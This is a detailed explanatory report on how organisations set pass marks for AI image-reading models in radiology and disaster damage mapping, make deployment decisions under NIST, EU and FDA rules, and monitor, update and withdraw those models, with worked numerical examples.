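Having radiologists read the image before they see the draft may only slightly reduce how often they follow the model's errors. In a study led by Filippo Pesapane, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly made 30% of the AI's ratings wrong by one category. Readers followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed their assessment to match it in 33.9% when they had already made their own, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

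In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants also answered before they saw the AI's advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct advice raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. A first reading therefore does not prevent people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. The reading is more useful if the radiologist records it, because software can then send cases where it differs from the draft to a second radiologist.

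Writing a full report first would use up most of the time a draft saves. A quicker method is for the radiologist to tick yes or no for a few urgent findings before opening the draft. If this takes ten seconds per X-ray, it uses about a third of the 29 seconds saved at Northwestern. A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day would then save about 32 minutes instead of 49.

Sending disagreements to another reader also takes time. When AI replaced one of two mammogram readers in a Swedish study, 38% more cases needed a joint decision, although the total number of readings fell.

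Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, roughly halved the rate at which Pesapane's readers followed wrong advice. But the readers always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so familiarity with the cases may have contributed. An older study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, found much less benefit from explanations. Clinicians given systematically biased AI advice were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, and the difference was not statistically significant. A VLM that marks the wrong part of an X-ray could also make a false finding more convincing, so a hospital should test the markings before relying on them.

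A hospital can measure how well its staff catch errors by planting some in draft reports for archived cases, outside patient care. If radiologists catch 20 of 30 urgent findings omitted from the drafts, their true detection rate is probably between 49% and 81%. Even this imprecise estimate shows that a radiologist's signature alone does not make the drafts safe.

The same exercise would suit damage assessors. Manzini and colleagues' check of disaster labels showed that a single reviewer can overlook errors, but people, not AI, had made those labels, so the results do not measure automation bias. An emergency agency could give assessors a map of a past disaster with some collapsed buildings deliberately labelled "no visible damage", and count how many of these labels they correct in the time they would have in a real response.

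## Turning test results into a deployment decision

Robustness test results should affect whether, where and how an organisation uses a model. For example, if a damage-mapping model fails only on hazy images, an agency can rely on it for clear images and have people read the hazy ones. The table shows who sets the pass mark and who makes the deployment decision under the main rules and guidance.

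| Instrument | Who sets the pass mark | Who decides on use or sale | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | The official who accepts the risk | The agency follows its own plan for stopping |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, guided by any harmonised standard | The provider, plus a notified body for an X-ray tool | The provider cannot lawfully sell the system |
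| US medical device law | The company proposes it and the FDA reviews it | The FDA | The company cannot sell the device for that use |
| ACR practice parameter | The hospital | The hospital | No set consequence, but the hospital can take the tool offline |
| SAFE AI | The humanitarian organisation | The organisation | Its final review can stop the project |
| National Bridge Inspection Standards | Nobody, for software | The bridge owner | No set consequence, and a qualified person inspects the bridge anyway |
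| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation | The organisation | NIST advises stopping safely if the risk is unacceptable |

Only the FDA and, for medical devices in Europe, a notified body can reject the pass mark a maker sets before sale. Elsewhere, the organisation that wants to sell or use the model also decides what counts as good enough. EU legislators did this deliberately, tying the required level of accuracy and robustness to a system's intended purpose in *Recital 74* of the AI Act. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) likewise "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves organisations to define a reasonable tolerance where no guidelines exist.

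### NIST's go or no-go decision

NIST's voluntary framework calls for one decision before testing and another after it. An organisation first describes the system's purpose, its users, the relevant laws, the likely harms and the people who will oversee the output. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), this description should be enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. A state that wants a VLM to replace its bridge inspectors can stop here, because federal rules require a qualified person at the bridge. A county that has nobody to read the images the model cannot handle can also stop here and save the cost of a test.

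After the tests, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it. By then, NIST expects the organisation to have evidence from conditions similar to real use. The remaining risk should be within the organisation's tolerance, and the system should fail safely when it receives something beyond its limits. For example, a damage map should label a district obscured by smoke "not assessed" rather than "no visible damage".

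NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion to the framework, lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Transferring a risk does little to reduce physical harm, because insurance can compensate a family after a missed building collapse but can't get people out sooner.

NIST is revising the framework. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a version for critical infrastructure, but the note is a plan for guidance that NIST has not finished.

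### Setting the pass mark

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for showing that a machine-learning component is safe. It lists three sources for deciding how much risk is acceptable: the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the views of people who know the setting. Almost no standards give numbers for VLMs, so current practice is usually the best place to start. For a cancer-screening system, Hawkins and colleagues would set the rates of true and false positives based on how well human experts perform and how closely someone checks the output.

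The comparison should be between two ways of working, such as reporting with and without model-generated drafts, and should cover each group of patients or buildings separately. If assessors miss 8% of damaged houses of every type, while a model misses 6% overall but 20% of damaged mobile homes, switching to the model would reduce the total number of misses but leave people in mobile homes worse off.

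Rejecting a tool because it still allows errors can also do harm. If radiologists miss 8% of findings alone and 6% with a tool, rejecting it leaves patients with the higher miss rate. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive. However, comparing a tool only with current practice can be too lenient when that practice is poor. If X-rays taken at night wait until morning for a radiologist, almost any tool looks like an improvement. The hospital should then also compare the tool with an ordinary alternative, such as paying a remote radiologist to read at night.

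Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm, and few people can say exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. It is easier to calculate the ratio at which the decision changes and then ask whether the true ratio is higher or lower. Suppose a tool has two settings, and B misses fewer cases than A but raises more false alarms. With $M$ for misses and $F$ for false alarms, B is better if one miss is worse than this many false alarms:

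$$w = \frac{F_B - F_A}{M_A - M_B}$$

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. The model misses 10 cases and raises 45 false alarms at setting A, and misses 5 and raises 120 at setting B. Setting B therefore avoids 5 misses but adds 75 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is worse than 15 false alarms. Most emergency doctors would probably agree that it is. In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, the same error rates would make B better only if a miss is worse than 165 false alarms. The clinic could reasonably choose setting A even though the hospital chose B.

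The organisation should compare the lower end of the confidence interval, rather than the measured score, with the pass mark. Otherwise a supplier could pass with a lucky result on a small test.

A buyer should also apply the pass mark to the worst condition that is realistic for its use. Saxena and colleagues measured the same accuracy, 88.4%, for the models Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B on clean everyday photographs. Under the most harmful of 133 degradations, Molmo2-8B lost 33.9 points and Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26.3. Molmo2-8B performed slightly better under mild degradations, so a buyer who looked only at those would have picked the model with the larger worst-case loss.

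Some degradations, such as a warped image, may be unrealistic because they never occur in the planned use. The buyer can leave these out of the decision and record why. Rarity alone is not a reason to leave out a degradation such as smoke after an earthquake.

### Four possible decisions

With pass marks and results for each condition, an organisation can make one of four decisions:

- deploy the model, if it passes in every realistic condition;
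- restrict it, if it fails only in conditions that staff or software can recognise beforehand;
- add a safeguard, such as a human reader, if tests show that this brings the failing condition above the pass mark;
- refuse it, if it fails in ordinary conditions or nobody can tell when it is failing.

Restricting when a model is used works only if staff can recognise the conditions in which it fails. They can see haze in a photograph and send the photograph elsewhere, but they cannot set aside the X-rays in which a rib hides a small pneumothorax, because they would have to find the pneumothorax first. For that kind of failure, the hospital needs a safeguard that covers every X-ray, or a different model.

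### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. After a hurricane, a drone photographs 10,000 buildings, one per image, and 800 of them are destroyed. Haze affects 30% of the images and is equally common over destroyed and standing buildings. In earlier tests, the model found 276 of 300 destroyed buildings in clear images (92%) and 70 of 100 in hazy ones (70%).

An agency that looks only at the clean score expects the model to miss 8% of 800 buildings, or 64. But 240 of the destroyed buildings are in hazy images, so the expected number is

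$$560 \times 0.08 + 240 \times 0.30 = 44.8 + 72 = 116.8$$

or about 117. The agency could send the 3,000 hazy images to people who find 90% of the destroyed buildings in them. That would reduce the misses to 44.8 + 24, or about 69. If one person reviews 60 images an hour, the work takes 50 staff hours.

The table compares this decision with the others. It assumes that people find 95% of destroyed buildings in clear images and that false alarms are equally common under every option.

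| Decision | Destroyed buildings missed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy on all images | 117 | 0 |
| Restrict to clear images | 45, plus 240 in areas marked "not assessed" | 0 |
| Add human review of hazy images | 69 | 50 |
| Refuse the model and have people read everything | 52 | 167 |

The choice depends on what else the staff could do with their time. Suppose the agency decided before the storm that review is worthwhile if it finds at least one more destroyed building for every two staff hours. Reading the hazy images finds 48 more buildings in 50 hours, which meets the rule. Reading the clear images as well takes another 117 hours and finds only 17 more, too few to meet it. The agency should therefore have staff read the hazy images and use the model for the clear ones. Five reviewers would finish in 10 hours, compared with 33 hours if they read everything.

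The least certain figure is the 90%, because people have to look through the same haze as the model. If they find a share $h$ of the destroyed buildings, the review adds $240(h - 0.70)$ to the number found. The agency's rule requires at least 25 in 50 hours, so $h$ must be at least

$$0.70 + \frac{25}{240} \approx 0.80$$

If people find less than about 80%, the agency should instead mark the hazy areas as "not assessed" and use the 50 hours for something else, such as planning another flight when the haze clears.

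The decision depends partly on the size of the test. If the reviewers found 90 of 100 destroyed buildings in a trial, the lower end of the confidence interval is 83%, which is above 80%. If they found 45 of 50, the lower end is 79%, so the agency should test them on more images before relying on them.

The share of hazy images does not affect the choice in this example. If only 10% of the images were hazy, the review would take about 17 hours and find 16 more buildings, which is the same rate of about one building per hour.

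Any software used to pick out the hazy images needs its own test. If it recognises only 80% of them and passes the other 20% to the model, the number of missed buildings rises from 69 to about 78.

### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case sets out why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and what evidence supports each step. Hawkins and colleagues use the term safety case, which they define as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Their method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce claims with supporting evidence and record their assumptions. The safety requirements must always cover both performance and robustness.

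An agency could write a short case for the hypothetical damage map. The main claim would be that the map is acceptably safe for deciding the order of searches after hurricanes in this county, provided people read the hazy images. This claim assumes that drones fly by day and that teams eventually search every building, and it rests on five smaller claims.

1. **The requirements address the main hazard.** A team may reach a destroyed building late because the map shows it as undamaged. Search coordinators reviewed the list of hazards and agreed that this was the most serious.

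2. **The pass marks are strict enough.** The lower end of the confidence interval must be at least 85% for clear images and 80% for hazy ones. The coordinators accepted somewhat more misses than human readers would make, in return for a complete map within 12 hours.

3. **The test images resemble those the map will receive.** The 400 destroyed buildings come from the county's last two hurricanes, and inspectors confirmed each one on the ground. Both storms hit the coast, however, so the evidence for inland housing is weak.

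4. **The system meets its pass marks.** On clear images, the lower end of the model's interval is 88%. On hazy images it is only 60%, so the model fails, and people read those images instead. The lower end of their interval is 83%.

5. **The installed system works as it did in the tests.** In an exercise, the filter sent hazy images to five reviewers, who finished within 10 hours. The map showed "not assessed" for each building until someone had read its image.

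Writing the case this way makes its weak points easier to find. If only two of the five reviewers can get to work after a hurricane, the review takes 25 hours and the fifth claim fails, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking such assumptions while the system is running. In one of their examples, developers assume that a self-driving car will detect pedestrians only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The haze filter similarly checks an assumption behind the map.

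The supplier has not disclosed how it trained the model, so the agency has no evidence for the learning stage and should record this gap in the case. AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning, mainly classification. It suits a VLM that assigns one of four damage labels, but a hospital that applies it to free-text reports has to work out for itself what counts as an error.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. A companion method, SACE, has eight stages and covers the whole system in its surroundings, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. For the damage map, that would include checking whether search teams can open it on their phones when the mobile network is down.

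A well-organized assurance case can still rely on a poor test set. The person who writes it usually wants the project to go ahead, so the agency should ask somebody else to look for ways each claim could be false.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

One argument for fixed numerical thresholds is that people easily relax a standard once they have seen the results. A project team that has spent a year on a tool will find reasons to accept 82% when the threshold was 85%. A number set in advance by someone outside the team is harder to explain away, and it lets a small hospital without statisticians reject a bad product. Under the AI Act's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, providers must fix their thresholds before testing but can choose the figures themselves.

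The revised DHS directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, which illustrates the risk of discretion. Tom Bowman told FedScoop, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification for a waiver.

The argument for judgement is that no single threshold suits every use. Finding 85% of collapsed buildings may be enough if the results only set the order in which teams search every house, but far too low if teams will skip unflagged houses. NIST therefore bases the deployment decision on an assessment of risks, costs and benefits in context, with input from a broad range of interested parties. Suppliers can also tune a product to a published threshold. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends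 to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

A fixed error limit also means little unless the test method is fixed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the reference answers by discussing them until they agreed, rather than by majority vote. A model with a 10% error rate under majority voting would have a 7% rate under discussion, so the choice of method would determine whether it met an 8% limit.

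National thresholds make the most sense where many organisations do nearly the same task, such as detecting a large pneumothorax on an adult's chest X-ray. A regulator could specify the reference standard, the minimum number of cases and the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and hospitals could set stricter limits. A single national threshold would not be helpful for damage maps, because the hazards, the housing and the uses of the maps vary too much. Each agency should still commit to its own thresholds before testing. If it later departs from them, someone outside the project should approve the exception and publish the reason.

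### Accepting weaker evidence in an emergency

After a disaster, an agency may have to choose between a poorly tested map and no map. Trapped people cannot wait for a full test, so the agency can reasonably accept weaker evidence, provided that it permits only narrow use of the map and sets a date for that permission to end.

DHS used a version of this approach in its 2023 directive on face recognition. The directive allowed the chief information officer to approve a use provisionally in urgent circumstances, as long as work on compliance started within 30 days, according to HSToday. The time limit applied only to starting the work, so a provisional approval could have lasted much longer than the emergency. A better rule would end the approval automatically unless the agency has completed the missing tests.

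Even a quick check can provide useful evidence. Suppose search teams have already confirmed 30 collapsed buildings and the map flags 24 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. In the earlier example of teams searching 1,000 buildings, a sensitivity of 63% would still cut the average wait from 50 hours to about 25, if the false-alarm rate stayed at 10% and the teams searched every building. The check may somewhat overstate the map's sensitivity, because the first collapsed buildings teams find tend to be the most obviously damaged.

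The same evidence would be far too weak for aid decisions, which can usually wait for inspections. Whoever grants emergency approval should therefore state which decision it covers, such as the order of searches for the next 72 hours, and who can end the approval early.

Hospitals can rarely use this argument for a drafting tool, because a radiologist can read the X-rays without the tool. An earthquake that brings in hundreds of injured people in one night might be an exception. The hospital could then use the tool to help decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, though a radiologist would still read them all.

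The argument also gets weaker each time an agency uses it. A county on a hurricane coast may have no tested map for one storm, but by the next season it has had months to build a test from that storm's images.

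## Monitoring the model, handling updates and withdrawing it

A decision to deploy a model is based on tests of one version under one set of conditions. After launch, a hospital may replace its scanners, a storm may hit a different kind of housing, and the supplier of the foundation model may release a new version. Performance can then drift, meaning that it changes over time as the inputs, the users or the model change.

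### What changes after launch

| What changes | Example | What appears in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or camera | A software upgrade makes X-rays brighter | A sudden jump in brightness, on one machine and from one date |
| Patients or hazards | A flood hits inland towns after years of coastal storms | Different findings or building types |
| Users' prompts | Doctors start asking about rib fractures | New words in the prompts, and perhaps more refusals |
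| Foundation model | The supplier replaces the version behind its online service | Different answers to identical images, often with a new length or format |

A model's performance can drift even if nobody changes the model. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries et al., 2023) describes a test of a commercial AI product on three years of images from a UK screening programme. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the share of women the AI would have recalled for more tests roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

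Users can also turn a product to a purpose it wasn't designed for, and a text box makes this easier. In April 2022, the FDA warned that clinicians might be using software to diagnose strokes when it only flags suspected ones.

### Why drift is hard to see

A hospital has reference answers when it tests a model but not when it uses the model in practice. The nearest substitute is the radiologist's signed report, which may repeat mistakes from the model's draft. If radiologists start to correct fewer drafts, the correction rate alone cannot show whether the model has improved or the radiologists have become less careful.

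Evidence that a model's output was wrong may arrive long after the output was used. A CT scan or a return visit may reveal a missed finding weeks later, and a bridge's next inspection may be two years away. A damage-mapping model may go unused between storms, so an agency that doesn't test it in the meantime could discover during the next emergency that the supplier has replaced it.

Monitoring the inputs helps because it needs no reference answers. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged. They found that monitoring a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the data, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. A change in the inputs can show a hospital where to check for a loss of accuracy, though it does not prove that accuracy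 has fallen.

### A monitoring routine

1. **Re-run a fixed test set on a schedule and after every update.** The images stay the same, so any change in the answers beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the product. The hospital should count changed answers as well as the total score. If two versions each get 450 of 500 cases right, the new one may have corrected 20 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. A fixed set cannot reveal changes in patients or scanners.

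2. **Have experts review a random sample of live cases.** The hospital can continue the blind rereading that it began during supervised use.

3. **Check the inputs every day.** Software can record each image's machine, software version, size and brightness, along with the share of drafts that report no findings. For a damage map, it can also compare the new images' resolution with that of the test images.

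4. **Set alarm limits in advance.** Each limit needs a named person who investigates and has the authority to stop the model.

5. **Test the fallback.** The hospital should switch the tool off for a day and see whether radiologists can keep up. Judging by the reporting times at Northwestern Medicine, a department that had reduced its staff to match the faster pace would need about 18% more reading time.

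Random samples are of little use for monitoring rare, urgent findings. At the rate seen in Northwestern's shadow deployment, a random sample of 200 reports a week would include one urgent pneumothorax about every 15 weeks. A hospital can instead look for patients who later received a chest drain or whose CT scan showed a pneumothorax, and check whether the earlier draft report included the finding.

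### Working out an alarm limit

Suppose reviewers find clinically significant errors in 4% of drafts when a hospital starts using the tool, and then check 200 randomly chosen reports each week. Some weeks will be worse than others by chance. A common limit is three standard deviations above the baseline $p_0$, for a sample of $n$ reports:

$$p_0 + 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = 0.04 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{200}} \approx 0.082$$

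The limit is about 8.2%, or 16.3 errors, so 17 or more errors trigger a review. The table shows how quickly this rule would detect a lasting rise in the error rate.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 0.3% | About 6 years |
| 6% | 9.5% | 10.6 weeks |
| 8% | 43% | 2.3 weeks |
| 10% | 79% | 1.3 weeks |

The rule rarely raises a false alarm and catches large changes quickly, but it is slow to detect a rise to 6%. The rise has a 50% chance of going unnoticed for seven weeks and a 5% chance of going unnoticed for 30. If the hospital produces 5,000 reports a week, the rise adds 100 faulty drafts each week, or an average of about 1,060 before the alarm.

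Checking 800 reports a week would shorten the average wait to about two weeks, but it would take four times as much work. Adding a rule to investigate after two weeks in a row with 13 or more errors would take less work. On its own, this rule would detect the rise in about eight weeks on average and give a false alarm about once every six years.

The hospital should also break the results down by imaging machine. If one machine in ten starts producing poor images and the model's error rate on that machine's images rises from 4% to 24%, the overall rate rises only to 6%. But in a weekly sample with 20 reports from that machine, reviewers would expect to find about five errors instead of one.

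The baseline needs enough data too. If it comes from 20 errors in 500 reports, the true error rate could be from about 2.6% to 6.1%.

### Planned changes

A company that changes an authorised device may need a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it make certain changes without one, if the FDA has agreed to the plan in advance. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

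A plan for updating a model describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA's August 2025 guidance says that companies should define how far a model's parameters may shift, notify users, and monitor performance across institutions and patient groups.

The plan for a model that drafts X-ray reports might allow the company to retrain the model on images from new portable machines, provided that it still passes the original test of sensitivity for pneumothorax and performs no worse than before for any patient group. Adding CT scans would change the intended use and fall outside the plan.

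The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider planned and included in the original conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

The FDA has not finalised its wider guidance on managing AI devices after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency published a draft in January 2025 and has made finalising it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in that year.

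### When the supplier changes the foundation model

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works best for changes that the device company controls. If the product uses another company's model through an online service, that supplier can change the model at a time the device company did not choose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the supplier's model can affect refusals, content policies and answer format. The device company may also have little access to information about how the model works. Even a new format could cause harm if the hospital's software searches draft reports for urgent findings and no longer recognises the wording.

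In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how companies should detect and assess such changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the options for controlling changes range from recording them in the company's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before making them. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that companies repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The nightly test is a sensible precaution, but it detects a change only after it has happened, so the company also needs to control when the new version goes live.

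The paper also raises the idea of voluntary foundation model master files. A supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device companies could refer to the file in their own submissions with the supplier's permission. Innolitics lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, spoke to MedTech Dive and compared the idea to the files that gel capsule makers submit so that the FDA can assess drugs that use the capsules.

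A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, and medical devices may be a small share of a large AI company's sales. A hospital also would not learn from a confidential file that the model had changed overnight.

Contracts can fill much of this gap, and they are also available to rescue agencies and bridge owners. A buyer could ask for:

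- **version pinning**, which keeps a named version in use until the buyer agrees to change it, and covers the prompt, filters and image processing as well as the model;
- written notice of changes, for example 60 days ahead, with the date on which the old version will stop working;
- a period in which both versions are available, so that the buyer can run them on the same images;
- a log of the version that produced each answer;
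- prompt notice of failures that other customers have found, and the right to suspend use without penalty.

Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning a version only postpones the change. A buyer that needs to keep the same version for longer can run an openly available model on its own computers, but it then has to maintain and secure the model itself.

### More monitoring for less certainty before sale

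The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring for generative devices: repeating the premarket benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and tracking drift. It also asks whether AI agents could do some of this work. An agent could check every report, but if it uses the same foundation model as the product, it may miss the product's errors.

The paper's most important question is whether stronger monitoring could justify "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks. Innolitics supports this trade-off, arguing that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. A small company could also use sales revenue to pay for some of the evidence, instead of running out of money before it sells anything. Innolitics sells its services to such companies,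 but the mammography upgrade supports its main argument, since a study on the old machine software would not have revealed the problem.

The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Monitoring also depends on companies and hospitals doing it well. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be" and that, in her experience, vendors do not always keep their products working well.

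The reluctance Lenz has seen at the FDA persists even though earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to resolve some questions about effectiveness. The FDA's quality rules require companies to verify a product again after a design change, but a generative device can drift even when its design stays the same. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers.

Relying on monitoring after sale makes more sense for common errors than for rare, dangerous ones. A hospital that reviews 200 drafts a week can learn within a month roughly how often they contain significant errors. But at the rate Northwestern recorded, its 12 hospitals would need about eight months to collect 100 urgent pneumothoraces. A company could find 100 such cases in hospital archives before sale, without exposing anyone to an unproven tool. The FDA could therefore require firm premarket evidence on urgent findings and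 leave more of the questions about local scanners and everyday wording until after sale.

The FDA already makes a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. The results may show whether companies collect useful evidence this way, but they will provide little information about image reading.

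### Who should do the monitoring

In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices in real use, including how to identify and manage "performance drift" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It asked about performance measures, expert review and sources of data once devices are on sale (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

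More than 100 replies arrived, and MedTech Dive describes a clear split:

- AdvaMed, which represents device companies, wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality rules and warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" new ones.
- The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry less risk and may not need monitoring.
- The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, partly because many rural hospitals lack the staff.
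- Patients asked for disclosure when a model changes, and for measures that count extra visits, delays and distress.

New scanner software can change the results of a model that stays the same, so the manufacturers' argument about locked models is weak. But hospitals cannot leave all the monitoring to manufacturers, because a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has upgraded its scanners, and the manufacturer needs the hospital's images and later diagnoses to measure errors. A workable division is for the manufacturer to re-run the fixed set and analyse results from all its customers, while each hospital reports equipment changes and supplies a reviewed sample.

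### Reporting incidents

In the US, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Errors in reports drafted by a model can easily go unreported, because once a radiologist signs the report, an omission looks like the radiologist's mistake. A hospital should keep the model's original draft with the signed report so that an investigator can compare them. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its reporting measures.

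The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts even if the system caused the harm indirectly, so a provider may have to report a death if a search team followed the system's map to the wrong street. These duties will apply to damage maps from December 2027, when the high-risk rules take effect.

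Manufacturers will continue to report most incidents with an X-ray tool under the Medical Device Regulation, which has similar deadlines. The regulation also requires them to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers therefore need a baseline and an alarm limit to comply.

### Withdrawing a model

Under the AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A hospital or agency that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. US federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the required practices. Other American users generally rely on their own rules and contracts.

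*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A US recall can mean a software correction, so some of the 60 devices may have stayed on the market.

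There appears to be no documented recall of a VLM that drafts radiology reports. That is weak evidence of safety, because a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. The agency apparently does not count UpDoc's cleared tool as generative AI, although the tool includes a language model.

The hospital can act on an alarm before it has a full explanation. If the errors started with an update, it can return to the previous version and re-run the fixed set. If they come from one scanner, it can stop using drafts for that scanner's images. If it cannot find the cause, it should switch the tool off and have radiologists report without drafts until the tool passes the original tests again.

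The hospital then has to deal with the reports it has already issued. Ten weeks at 5,000 a week is 50,000 reports, far too many to read again. The version log and the input checks can narrow the search to the affected dates and machines. Radiologists can start with reports that a colleague signed without changes and where the patient has had no later scan, because missed findings in that group are the least likely to have been discovered.
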